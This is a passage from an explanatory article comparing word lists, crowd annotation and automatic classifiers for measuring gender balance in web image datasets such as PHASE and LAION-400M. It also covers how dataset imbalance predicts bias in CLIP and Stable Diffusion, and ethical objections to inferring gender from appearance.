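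The resulting annotations, called PHASE, cover 35,347 people in 18,889 images. A program detected people and the team removed bad detections by hand. Three crowd workers then labelled each person "man", "woman" or "unsure". The workers saw only the part of the image containing that person, so they could guess from clothing but not from the rest of the scene. All three agreed for 92.5 percent of the people. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89.

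The PHASE labels were 63.6 percent male and 35.1 percent female. Garcia and colleagues compare this gap of 28.5 points with the 23.7 points in COCO's human annotations and conclude that the web data are less balanced. But the COCO annotators did not assign a gender to more than a quarter of the people, which shrinks both percentages and the gap between them. Among people who were assigned a gender, men make up 64 percent in PHASE and 67 percent in COCO, so COCO is slightly less balanced by this measure.

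In PHASE's web images, workers labelled the activity as sport for 26.9 percent of the men but 5.1 percent of the women. If web captions often call people playing sport "striker" or "surfer" rather than "man" or "woman", a list of gendered words will miss many more men than women.

### A classifier for LAION-400M

PHASE covers fewer than one in a hundred of the images in Conceptual Captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used programs to label a whole web dataset, or at least the 376 million pairs they could still download. They proceeded in four steps:

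1. A detector drew boxes around people. The team removed boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because in a test with shrunken PHASE images, automatic labels became unreliable below that size.
2. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed (people of both genders) or unclear.
3. The team chose 100,000 boxes, 25,000 per category, on which the models agreed. For some of the scarce "mixed" boxes, they accepted agreement between two of three models.
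4. They used 80 percent of these to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled all 199.9 million remaining boxes.

About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women, so men are about 55 percent of the people with a gender label. This is a much smaller majority than in COCO or PHASE.

The classifier gave the same answer as the three original models for 97.2 percent of its test images. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test images came from the same 100,000 boxes. The three models had all agreed on only about 73 percent of the three million, so the test leaves out most of the difficult cases, much as a conflict rule does.

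Tests against human labels are more informative. When the choice was only between male and female, the classifier matched 95 percent of the labels in PHASE and 90 percent in FACET, which was also labelled by people. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to errors in FACET, partly because the predictions of several other models also differed from 10 to 13 percent of its labels. They looked at some of these mismatches and often found the human label odd. This is reasonable support for their explanation, but models that make the same errors would also differ from human labels on the same images.

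In a further check, two people labelled 648 images. The classifier never confused male with female, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators chose "unclear", particularly when clothing suggested one and most of the person was hidden. Dora Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for the two-word list in COCO. If the classifier swapped male and female 0.2 percent of the time, about a quarter of 648-image samples would show no swaps, but about 300,000 people in LAION-400M would be given the wrong gender.

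### Predicting a model's bias from its data

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the gender balance of the data with the bias of models for more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took the captions that contained it, kept the images showing only men or only women, and calculated the female share. They then measured whether CLIP associated the word more with pictures of women or of men. For Stable Diffusion, they measured the share of women in images generated from the word. A linear fit has the form

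model bias = a + b × dataset bias.

It explained 57 to 71 percent of the word-to-word variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which pictures represented men and women, and about 64 percent for Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as explaining 60–70 percent of gender bias.

The 60–70 percent figure measures how well the data predict which words lean male or female, and by how much relative to other words. It doesn't separate the bias caused by the data from the bias added by the models. If a model doubled the imbalance for every word, the fit would still explain 100 percent of the variation, and the slope b would double.

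The method removes one problem with word lists, since a picture of a sailor counts whether or not its caption includes a gendered word. But the caption must still contain the word "sailor". If web writers use sports names such as "surfer" less often for women, as the people in Harrison and colleagues' study did, women will make up a smaller share of the pictures captioned "surfer" than of all pictures of surfing.

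### Testing models with labels from similar models

Researchers now commonly use labels made by models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to label the gender of every face in a set of web images. The prompt left out the search term that had returned each image, so the term couldn't influence the label.

Errors shared by both models are harder to prevent. Suppose a labelling model and a captioning model both misidentify women in hard hats as men. In a test with pictures of 1,000 women, 50 of them in hard hats, the captioning model has a true error rate of 5 percent. But the labelling model puts those 50 pictures in the male group, where the caption "man" counts as correct, so the measured error rate is zero.

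Several of the studies above run this risk. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to classify pictures from Stable Diffusion, which uses part of CLIP to process prompts. Girrbach and colleagues classified Stable Diffusion's pictures with one of the three models that had labelled their training sample, and built their classifier from a CLIP-type model.

Girrbach and colleagues chose three models with different language components and training data to make shared mistakes less likely. Seshadri and colleagues had seven people label 200 images, and CLIP matched the majority label for 98 percent of them. Girrbach and colleagues' fit explained 71 percent of the variation when they tested CLIP on their own images, and still explained 64 percent on PHASE images, which people had labelled. Shared errors therefore can't account for most of the result, though the dataset side of the comparison still relied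 on the classifier.

### The objection to inferring gender from appearance

Some critics would object even to more accurate labels. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition and found that 94.8 percent treated gender as binary. Systems built this way can't classify non-binary people correctly and are likely to misclassify other trans people. Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one group are discrimination, and that the consequences can be serious if, for example, a building uses the technology to control access to toilets.

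Keyes argues that a person's gender depends on self-knowledge, and objects that recognition systems assign it without asking. Adding trans people to the training data would not answer this objection. The argument is about software, but its premise applies equally to crowd workers and caption writers who judge a stranger's gender by appearance.

Keyes recommends asking people or using what they disclose, for example by searching social media profiles for pronouns and terms such as "enby", an informal word for a non-binary person. That is also a keyword search, but it uses people's descriptions of themselves, which web photographs seldom come with. In a Twitter study that Keyes discusses, 2,433 users had described themselves with words such as "wife" or "girl", but software that judged their profile pictures recognised only 82 percent of them as female.

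Garcia and colleagues and Girrbach and colleagues reply that nobody can measure an imbalance between groups without labeling the groups. They present their labels as perceived gender and use them for statistics about groups. This is a good answer for an audit of how models treat people who look male or female, since a model given only a picture can respond only to appearance. It doesn't help non-binary people, whom the audit leaves out. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories contribute to this erasure.

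Unlike a table of statistics, a classifier also creates a risk that others will use it to identify individuals. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender labels and classifier only on request, and their terms prohibit surveillance and commercial profiling.

### Choosing a method

| | Word list | Crowd annotation | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing once the captions are available | Payment for several judgements per person, plus checks | Computing, plus human labels for validation |
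| Coverage | Only captions that state a gender; 59.5% in the LAION occupation sample, even with names included | Usually a small sample; 35,347 people in PHASE | Nearly every detected person above a minimum size; 199.9 million boxes in LAION-400M |
| Typical error | Misses that depend on gender and role; words that refer to someone else | Assumptions that the workers share | Gender inferred from clothing; errors shared with the models under test |
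| Ethical objection | Repeats a writer's description, usually without the person's consent | Strangers assign gender by appearance | The same, at a much larger scale and with a reusable tool |

Whether an audit should use human annotators or a gender classifier depends on how many questions it has to answer. Three judgements for each box in LAION-400M would require about 600 million answers, so crowd annotation of the whole dataset is unrealistic. But a researcher who wants to know the share of women among pictures of nurses needs only about 1,000 of those pictures, chosen at random, for a margin of error of three percentage points, and people can label them in a few days. A classifier is much easier to justify when a study compares thousands of words, as Girrbach and colleagues' does.
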